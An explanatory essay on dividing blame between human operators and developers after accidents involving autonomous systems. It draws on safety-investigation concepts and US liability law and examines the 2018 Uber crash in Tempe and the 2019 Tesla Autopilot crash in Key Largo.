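# Separating operator negligence from system fault when autonomous systems cause harm

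## How investigators and courts decide who was at fault

When an autonomous system causes harm, investigators and courts have to work out how much of the fault lies with the person in charge of it and how much with the companies that built it and put it to use. An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts for some time without step-by-step human control, such as a self-driving car, a factory robot or an AI agent (software that carries out a task by taking actions in other programs). The operator is the person who runs or supervises the system when the harm occurs, such as a safety driver, a machine worker or an engineer using an agent. The developer is the company that designs and builds the system, called the manufacturer if the system is a physical product. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and decides its settings, permissions and supervision. A company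 can be both developer and deployer, and a person who works alone may be both operator and deployer.

Most of these systems have safeguards that stop an error from becoming harm, such as a guard, an automatic brake, a limit on permissions or a second person. In the most disputed accidents, somebody skipped a safeguard, switched it off or set it up wrongly. That mistake is usually easy to see, because it can be tied to a time and a person, and often there is video. The design decision that made the mistake dangerous may be years old and may be recorded only in the developer's files. An inquiry that stops at the first clear error will therefore tend to find the operator at fault.

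In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot carries parcels along city pavements while its operator, a self-employed contractor, watches it on a screen. The obstacle sensor keeps stopping the robot in front of drifting plastic bags, so the operator switches the sensor off. The robot continues at full speed without displaying an alarm. It hits a bystander who steps backwards into its path while taking a photograph, and her injuries cost her $100,000.

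### Two inquiries into one accident

A safety investigator who studied the robot would ask what could prevent the next collision. A civil court would decide who must pay for this one, and a criminal court whether anyone deserves punishment. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, focuses on prevention. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report on a fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, states in its front matter that the Board "does not assign fault or blame". It adds that federal law forbids the use of any part of such a report in a civil action for damages.

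The federal regulation reproduced in eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* distinguishes the Board's accident report, which contains its finding of probable cause, from the factual reports that individual investigators write. The ban covers the accident report, but litigants may use the factual reports. A jury can therefore hear how far a car took to stop in the investigators' braking tests, but not what the Board concluded from them. A party also cannot introduce those conclusions through a hired expert. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a federal court in Washington State struck out both an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

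A practical reason to keep the two inquiries apart is that people are less willing to describe their own errors to someone who can punish them, and no one can learn from those errors until they are described. In *Achieving a safe culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1998) cites two designers of aviation reporting systems who found that staff report more readily when the body collecting the reports has no power to discipline anyone.

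The law separates the Board's findings from blame more clearly than the Board's wording does. The Board still issues a "probable cause", and its Tempe report gives this as the operator's failure to watch the road, while listing the company's failings as contributing factors. Most readers will take that as a ranking of blame, despite the disclaimer.

The two inquiries can also reach different answers without either being wrong. An investigator may recommend that the robot slow to a crawl whenever its sensor is off, even if no reasonable developer would have thought of this beforehand. A court could not then find the developer negligent for omitting it. A court may also find the operator badly at fault while the investigator has little to recommend about that operator, because a replacement would face the same screen, plastic bags and switch.

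### What safety investigators look for

*Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes two ways of explaining an accident. In the person approach, the cause is somebody's carelessness, forgetfulness or recklessness, and the remedy is discipline, retraining or another written procedure. In the system approach, people will always make errors, and what matters after an accident is "not who blundered, but how and why the defences failed". Reason says the person approach survives because blaming an individual is emotionally satisfying, suits managers who would like to keep the institution out of the matter, and is legally more convenient, at least in Britain. He objects that it leaves in place the circumstances behind the error, which provoke similar errors in different people, often the best ones. He cites a finding from aviation maintenance, where reviewers judged some 90% of quality lapses blameless.

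Reason's terms have become standard. An active failure is an error or violation by someone in direct contact with the system, and its effect is usually immediate and short-lived. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, builders, procedure writers or managers introduced earlier, and it can lie dormant for years. Reason pictures the defences of a hazardous system as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. Harm occurs when holes in many slices briefly line up. At Chernobyl, the operators committed active failures when they broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. In the robot case, the active failure is the operator's click on the sensor switch. The latent conditions are a sensor that cannot tell a plastic bag from a person, a switch that works with one click, and software that permits full speed without the sensor.

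Investigators concentrate on latent conditions, such as a badly placed switch, because people can find them before they cause harm, whereas it is hard to predict which error a person will make next. But a latent condition is not in itself evidence of fault. Every design has some, and Reason notes that the decisions behind them may have been mistaken "but they need not be". Even a long list of them does not establish that anybody should have chosen differently.

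Active failures also differ in ways that matter for blame. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, separates unintended errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. Errors can be slips, lapses or mistakes. If the robot's operator reached for the camera button and hit the sensor switch beside it, that would be a slip. Turning the sensor off for cleaning and forgetting to turn it back on would be a lapse, and wrongly believing that a second sensor covered the same area would be a mistake. Switching the sensor off to save time, despite knowing the rule, would be a violation.

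Classifying the failure also helps in choosing a remedy. Slips and lapses happen to experienced people doing familiar work, so training does not eliminate them, but a better layout makes them rarer. Good training does prevent mistakes, though HSE warns that outsiders often take a mistake by a poorly trained worker for a violation. HSE observes that violations are rarely malicious and that most come from a wish to get the job done, often with badly designed or maintained equipment. It advises investigators to find out why a person failed instead of stopping at "operator error", and companies not to assume that an operator will always be present, notice the problem and act at once.

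That assumption is weakest where the operator's only job is to watch. Automation complacency is the decline in a person's monitoring of a machine that rarely fails. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a scale for measuring this tendency, gives three conditions for it: a person is monitoring an automated system, they check it less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. Researchers have observed complacency in experts as well as novices. In one experiment the paper cites, people caught more of the machine's failures when it failed often, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. The NTSB concludes that the better the automation, the more likely its operator is to miss its failures. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a study of supervisory work, describes how people who have gone from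 controlling a system to passively supervising it may also struggle to understand what has gone wrong and choose the right response. A developer or deployer that relies on a watching human as its last safeguard is using one with a well-known rate of failure, even though nobody can predict which operator will look away, or when.

To decide whether a particular operator deserves blame, safety specialists often use the substitution test, which Reason credits to Johnston, a human factors specialist and airline training captain. They imagine replacing the operator with someone from the same workplace who has similar qualifications and experience. They then ask whether the substitute, seeing events as they appeared at the time, would probably have behaved differently. If not, blaming the operator mainly hides the system's weaknesses. Another version of the test is to ask the operator's real colleagues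 whether they could be sure they would not have done something similar.

Reason illustrates the judgement with three aircraft technicians who each miss a dangerous crack in a fuselage at night. The first uses a work stand and bright lights, as the airline requires, and is unlucky. The second walks beneath the aircraft with a torch to save effort, knowingly making a miss more likely. The third also inspects from the ground by torchlight, but the stand is broken, there are no strong lights, the shift is short-staffed and the aircraft is about to leave. The second and third technicians broke the same rule, but Reason holds the company responsible in the third case because the equipment made it impossible to do the work and follow the procedure. Whether someone broke a rule therefore cannot by itself determine who was at fault.

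The substitution test can excuse a dangerous habit because it is common. If every operator who rents the robot switches off the sensor, any substitute would have done so too. That result is useful to an investigator, since a habit shared by everyone points to the equipment, but it may be too lenient for deciding on discipline. NHS England's *Being fair tool*, which hospitals use after incidents that harm patients, addresses this problem by adding steps. Staff may use it only once a review of the wider system has begun and has raised concerns about an individual. If peers would have acted the same way, the inquiry stays with the system unless there is reason to suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. Otherwise, the reviewers ask whether a workable protocol existed, whether there was any sign of recklessness or intent to harm, whether illness or substance use played a part, and whether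 other circumstances mitigate what the person did. Reason rejects a general amnesty because a small share of unsafe acts are egregious, and because the colleagues of someone who habitually bends the rules know who it is and are the most likely to get hurt.

When an AI agent causes harm, the error closest to the harm may be the software's own, so investigators also have to explain why the software erred. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts the methods of accident investigation to this case. It places the agent's "cognitive errors", such as misreading a request, closest to the incident. Contributing to these errors are contextual factors, such as an unclear task or access to more tools than the task needs, and system factors that the developer controls, such as training data and the standing instructions given to the model. To check for these errors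 and factors, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used, which public incident reports seldom contain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) would add organisational records showing who changed a permission, which safeguards existed on paper and who approved an exception. It finds no standard monitoring or reporting requirement that would make companies keep all this material in comparable form. Without these records, the operator's last instruction may be the best-documented event leading to the harm.

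### What a court has to find

A court can hold only legal persons responsible, meaning people and organisations. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that under current American law an AI system cannot be a defendant, bear fault or compensate anyone. A bystander injured by a delivery robot therefore has to trace her injury to the operator or the developer.

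Her claim against the operator is for negligence. She must show that the operator owed her a duty of care, breached it by acting less carefully than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused her a loss. To prove causation, she must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach (but-for cause) and that the breach and the injury are connected closely enough in law, which usually depends on whether harm of that kind was foreseeable. Lawyers often call this second requirement proximate cause.

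One event can have several but-for causes. *Products Liability Claims* (2025), a set of Massachusetts model jury instructions, explains this to jurors and tells them to consider whether the defect "made a difference". The robot would have stopped if the operator had left the sensor on, and it would not have moved if the developer's software had prevented it from driving without the sensor. Both choices made a difference, so the but-for test keeps both parties in the case but does not help divide the fault between them.

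The bystander can also sue the developer under product liability law, where the condition of the product counts for more than the care that went into it. American courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, courts weigh the dangers of the design against its advantages and against the safer designs available. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instructions include one for each test, and under the risk-benefit instruction the burden of proof can shift to the defendant. In Massachusetts, the plaintiff has to show that a feasible alternative design would have reduced the risk without costing too much or spoiling the product's performance, and consumer expectations are one factor among several. If a few lines of code could have capped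 the robot's speed while the sensor was off, that would be strong evidence of a design defect under the Massachusetts rule.

The developer will probably reply that its manual told operators never to disable the sensor. A developer can be liable for failure to warn if it omits or obscures a warning about a foreseeable danger. A clear warning defeats that claim, but not always a claim of defective design. *Products Liability Claims* states that a manufacturer cannot escape liability by warning of a serious danger that a slight change in design would have prevented. Following industry custom is not a complete defense either, since the industry's standard may itself have been too lax.

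A better argument for the developer is that the operator misused the product. The outcome then depends largely on whether the misuse was foreseeable, meaning that a developer could reasonably have expected it and therefore has to design for it. In Massachusetts, a seller is liable for foreseeable misuse. California leaves more room to divide fault. There, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was unforeseeable and was the sole cause of the injury, according to the notes to Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*. Otherwise, jurors may consider misuse when they divide the fault, according to the notes to Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability*.

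In a negligence claim, the developer would make the same point by arguing superseding cause, a later act so unforeseeable that the law treats it as ending the earlier party's responsibility. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) places the burden of proof on the defendant, who must show, among other things, that a reasonable person would consider the later conduct highly unusual or extraordinary. A developer that built a switch into the control screen will have difficulty showing that an operator's use of it was extraordinary, especially if the developer's own records show other operators using it every week.

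For automated vehicles, whether an operator misused the system often depends on its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds and conditions in which it is designed to work. If a robot's developer specified dry pavements and walking pace, an operator who sends it across a busy car park has used it outside that domain. This counts against the operator, but it also raises the questions of whether the developer expected people to do it and whether the robot could have recognised the car park and refused to enter.

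AI agents make foreseeability harder to apply. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that when a person steers a chatbot prompt by prompt, the law tends to treat the software as a sophisticated tool and the user as responsible for the result. *Acting with AI* (2026) contends that this approach fails for agents, because the developer cannot predict which false output a model will produce and the user cannot predict which steps it will take. If nobody could have foreseen how the harm came about, proximate cause becomes a label that courts attach afterwards. One reply is to define the danger more generally, since everyone knows that agents sometimes go wrong, even if nobody can predict how. Jurors in Massachusetts already apply roughly this standard, because a plaintiff there need not prove that the defendant foresaw the precise way the harm occurred. *Acting with AI* accepts that general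 foreseeability can establish a duty of care but objects that it gives no guidance on dividing fault among several parties. The objection is sound, and it applies to the delivery robot as well as to software agents.

*Operational Agency* (2026) offers a partial answer based on what the user could see. It argues that if a developer's architecture hides an agent's actions from the user, the user's failure to step in is a foreseeable result of that design and cannot be a superseding cause. This is a scholar's proposal and does not bind courts, but it closely fits the ordinary rule that a superseding cause must be extraordinary, since it is not extraordinary for a user to fail to stop something they cannot see.

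### From percentages to money

Suppose the jury puts 60% of the fault on the operator, 30% on the developer and 10% on the bystander for stepping back without looking. These figures are the jurors' judgement of how far each party fell short, not the result of a formula. Dividing responsibility this way is called comparative fault. How much the bystander receives depends on two further rules, one for the victim's own fault and one for cases with several defendants. Nguyen and colleagues set out both rules for a loss of the same size.

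Under ordinary comparative fault, the victim loses 10% of her damages for her share of the fault and is entitled to $90,000. If each defendant owes only its own share, which is called several liability, the operator owes $60,000 and the developer $30,000. If the operator has no money or insurance, she collects $30,000 and bears the remaining $70,000. Under joint and several liability, she can demand the full $90,000 from either defendant, so the developer pays all of it. The developer can then seek $60,000 from the operator, but in this case the operator cannot pay. Under contributory negligence, an older rule that bars a victim's claim if she was at all at fault, she receives nothing.

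| Rule | She recovers if both can pay | She recovers if the operator has no money |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault, several liability | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |

Many American states use compromise rules with a threshold of 50% or 51% of the fault. In some, only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault is liable for the whole sum. The penniless operator then cannot pay its $90,000 share and the developer owes only its own $30,000, so the bystander is no better off than under several liability. If the jury had assigned the 60% to the developer instead, she would have collected everything. Other states bar a victim who bears half the fault or more from recovering anything, so a bystander 49% at fault would be entitled to 51% of her damages, and one 50% at fault to nothing.

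## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own driving system in a Volvo XC90 and was running the test, so Uber was both developer and deployer. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down for five of the last six seconds. Unlike in the delivery robot example, where the operator disabled the safeguard, Uber itself had set up the car so that Volvo's automatic emergency braking turned off whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB documented the operator's conduct and the company's decisions in enough detail to test what each contributed to the death.

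### The last six seconds

Uber's car detected its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, so it treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing path from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's past positions and started the prediction again.

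Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
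| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds and car plans to slow gradually |
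| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The software kept detecting Herzberg, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. The car slowed slightly before the alarm because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction, not in response to her.

Uber had written special rules for emergencies, which it defined as situations that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and plan another path, or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. After that second, if braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked up to the limits. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed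 gradually, because Uber had ruled out hard braking that would only make a crash less severe.

Uber told investigators that it did not want false alarms to trigger extreme manoeuvres. Such manoeuvres are themselves risky in traffic. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. But the rules relied on the operator to handle the most urgent hazards, and in Tempe she heard no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

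### What the operator was doing

About 15 minutes before the drive, the camera facing the driver's seat recorded Vasquez taking a phone from her backpack and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. According to records that police obtained from streaming companies, her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 pm. The crash happened at 9:58, after 39 minutes on public roads, so the show began about three minutes before the car reached them.

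The NTSB measured the operator's gaze from the video. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console. Her longest glance down lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five, which left her about one second to respond.

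Her account of that night has changed. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet on the dashboard, but the tablet recorded no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. She was not watching the road on either account, but the difference matters for blame because reading an employer's messages is a better excuse for looking down than watching television.

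### The safeguards Uber had removed

Volvo had fitted the XC90 with a system that warns the driver of a pedestrian ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. Both companies told the NTSB that Volvo's system was incompatible with Uber's. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between conflicting commands. Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects. It braked less hard and never braked just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

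Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other logged unusual events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber simplified the logging with a tablet and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, which allowed the company to run more cars. The remaining operator had no backup and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

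Uber could still have caught inattentive operators by reviewing footage from the inward-facing cameras. Supervisors rarely did so, and usually only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because of those cases, phone use behind the wheel was foreseeable to Uber. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

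Uber also knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them. Yet the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking. Nobody at Uber had the sole job of noticing such gaps, because the self-driving group had no safety division and its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

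### What would have prevented the death

As the NTSB concludes, an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Herzberg was about 350 feet away when the radar detected her, but the car was still leaving a curve, where drivers seldom scan beyond their own lane. It reached the straight road 3.9 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped short of her. One who noticed her as early as the radar did would have had 3.5 seconds to do so. The NTSB puts the time available for detecting her and starting to respond at 2 to 4 seconds.

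In *Death By Uber 4*, Green, a human factors specialist who has served as an expert witness, disputes this. He argues that many ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg, because she wore dark clothes, pushed a dark bicycle and came from the side at a place where nobody expected a pedestrian. He thinks that someone supervising reliable automation would have been slower still, and concludes that Vasquez's looking away did not affect the outcome. He has a point about the visibility evidence. A police officer driving the same car four nights later saw a colleague in similar clothing from 637 feet, but was travelling at 5 mph and knew what to look for. But Green's conclusion goes too far, because even an operator who braked too late to stop would have hit Herzberg at a lower speed.

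The evidence on Volvo's braking is stronger. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the conditions on a closed track with a standard 2017 XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The warning alone might also have helped, since it would have reached Vasquez 2.3 seconds earlier than Uber's alarm did.

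Uber's later work weakens any defence that interference prevented it from leaving Volvo's system on at the time. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority. In product liability terms, a safer alternative design was feasible.

The effect of a different braking rule is less certain. The NTSB concluded that not braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads riskier. According to the car's data, it was travelling at 43.2 mph and was about 73 feet from impact when the software recognised the emergency. Stopping would have taken roughly 68 feet at 0.92 g, a deceleration police determined was possible on that road. Immediate full braking might therefore have stopped the car just in time, or left it moving slowly at impact, since brakes take a moment to build up force.

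Dropping the one-second delay and the rule against braking hard just to make a crash less severe, while keeping Uber's other limits, would have achieved much less. Because braking could increase by only 5 metres per second cubed, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g but had only 1.2 seconds before impact. It would probably have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39.

The software lost more time in the 4.4 seconds before the emergency rules applied, when it misjudged her path. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. That version identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. Uber had changed both the path prediction and the braking, so the result is evidence against the original design as a whole but doesn't show the effect of the braking rule alone.

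The effect a second operator would have had can only be inferred. The NTSB says a second operator could spot a hazard and remind the driver of the job. But the second operator's main task was logging events on a laptop, so he or she might have been looking down at the same moment as Vasquez. It seems more likely that a colleague in the next seat would have discouraged Vasquez from streaming a television show at all.

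### Why the operator became the probable cause

The NTSB had good evidence that any one of several changes would have saved Herzberg or made the collision less severe. It still voted 3–0 to name the operator's inattention as the probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

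This is partly because the NTSB expects experimental software to fail, so it looks at the safeguards between those failures and the public. The operator was the last of these safeguards, with a clear view of the road and probably enough time to act. But this reasoning does not settle the order, because Volvo's braking was also a safeguard, and the evidence that it would have worked is at least as good as the evidence for the operator.

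Green suggests that the NTSB was following a tradition in transport safety of calling the event closest in time to the crash the probable cause and earlier events contributing factors. He objects that it did not do so consistently, because Herzberg's step into the car's path and the software's failure were just as close in time. He thinks the Board chose Vasquez more because of familiar biases, such as the tendency to explain people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. He offers no direct evidence that these biases influenced the Board.

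Board members described a wider failure. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, Insurance Journal reported. In a statement attached to the report, vice chairman Bruce Landsberg used the term "automation complacency" for both Uber and Vasquez. He argued that the company had stopped putting a second person in the car because the tests were going well, much as she had stopped watching because the car was driving well.

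The research that the NTSB cites suggests that Vasquez's inattention was predictable. Investigators and researchers have found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It is milder when the task is simple, but the automation Vasquez was watching was reliable, which encourages complacency, and she had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk.

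If the effect is typical, the substitution test points to a fault in the system. Uber caught 18 operators with phones, which suggests that the Tempe operator was not unusual, but the company reviewed so little footage that nobody can say how many of her colleagues would have done the same.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, proposes a reason why operators get blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control over an automated system bears the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish argues that this can be accidental or intentional, and that it happens because companies and engineers spread control among many people while responsibility stays with the person nearest the harm.

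She develops the idea from two older accidents. In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no instrument that directly showed the reactor's water level. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, the autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots then had to fly manually in conditions that years of automated flying had left them poorly prepared for. In both cases the press focused on human error.

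Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has studied the system. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault.

Within days of the Tempe crash, news sites and television channels were repeating footage of the safety driver, Vasquez, glancing down and then gasping, and coverage turned to her as the cause. The Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, though charges against the driver were possible. Elish questions whether it was reasonable to give anyone the job of safety driver, given how badly people take over from automation at short notice. She notes that Google had already changed the direction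 of its self-driving programme after deciding that it could not reasonably solve this handover problem.

One reply is that Vasquez had more control than the people in Elish's other cases. The Three Mile Island operators acted on misleading instruments, whereas Vasquez needed only to look through the windscreen and could take over at any moment by braking or steering. Uber had told her in training that phones were forbidden, and Arizona law prohibits watching video while driving. The NTSB called her 26.5-second glance a clear example of deliberate engagement in distraction. In HSE's terms she committed a violation, which began before the car reached a public road.

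This reply refutes the claim that she was merely a scapegoat. Complacency research explains why a person's attention drifts during a long, uneventful watch, and her earlier trips may explain why watching a television show seemed safe to her. But the research does not show that she was unable to leave the phone in her bag. She is more like the aircraft technician in Reason's example who skipped the work stand to save effort than the one whose stand was broken.

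But Uber was also at fault, because it had left Vasquez to watch the car alone after dismissing other operators for using their phones. Elish's argument is most convincing as a warning that an obvious violation can hide other faults. If Vasquez had been daydreaming with her eyes on the road, the same software, braking rules and staffing could still have killed Herzberg, and investigators would have had no video of an operator looking at her lap.

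### One defendant

Prosecutors treated the operator and the company separately. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, so its prosecutors passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her office did not explain the decision further, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), so we cannot tell whether prosecutors thought Uber's conduct was not bad enough to be criminal or doubted that they could prove a crime by a corporation. They made the decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report.

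Fortune (2019) reported that Polk's letter said police should investigate Vasquez further. The case returned to Maricopa County, where authorities charged her with negligent homicide in late August 2020, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Safety Driver Charged With Negligent Homicide in Arizona Test Incident* (2020). In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court can reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completes her probation.

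At the hearing, the two sides again disputed who had been in control. Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame because a death was bound to happen eventually once the company removed the second employee. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, answered that the defendant "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road, NHPR reported. The plea spared Vasquez a homicide conviction, but it also meant that no jury decided how far Uber's design and staffing excused her.

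Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no civil jury weighed that evidence in a claim against the company either. A jury could have assigned each party a percentage of the fault. Without a civil trial, the NTSB's ranking of the causes is the only official one.

### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had reversed most of the decisions that the NTSB criticised. Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on. The software kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to soften a crash, and let braking build up four times as fast. It put a second person back in the car and installed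 a camera system that sounds a chime and reports to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, so the result is weak evidence about whether the old rule had been necessary at 45 mph. The company also created a separate safety department and began setting up a formal system for managing risk. In April 2024, after another developer had acquired the self-driving group, the NTSB closed its recommendation that Uber complete that system, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. In December 2020, it had closed a recommendation that the association of state motor vehicle administrators tell states about the crash and encourage them to vet testing plans.

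The four recommendations that remain open concern government oversight. In two of them, the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to require developers to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. NHTSA (2020) declined to require them, saying that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way forward. It asked the NTSB to classify this response as acceptable, but the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed both recommendations as open with an unacceptable response in April 2026. In the other two, the NTSB asked Arizona to require developers to apply before testing, with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and to have experts review the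 applications. More than six years later, the NTSB was still waiting for the state's response.

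## The Tesla Autopilot crash in Key Largo and Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph, crossed a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Unlike the Tempe crash, this one reached a civil jury, which put 33% of the fault on Tesla.

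McGee owned his car and decided when to use Autopilot, so he was both operator and deployer. Tesla, unlike Uber, was only the manufacturer. Nobody at Tesla supervised him, although the car logged his driving in detail.

### The driver and his record

In 2019, Autopilot combined a cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. It was a "Level 2" system on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, so the driver had to watch the road throughout and remained responsible for the car. Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts that both sides accepted.

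On Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road, the cruise control would not go above 45 mph, so McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal, but the car kept steering. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound a warning about them. Autopilot shut itself off, with a visual alert, 1.65 seconds before impact.

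McGee admitted fault at once, telling the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at 62 mph, and that spotting stop signs was his job, not the car's. But he also testified that he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and had expected it to stop for a parked car. A driver can know that he is in charge and still believe that the car will catch his mistakes. Much of the lawsuit was about whether Tesla had encouraged that belief.

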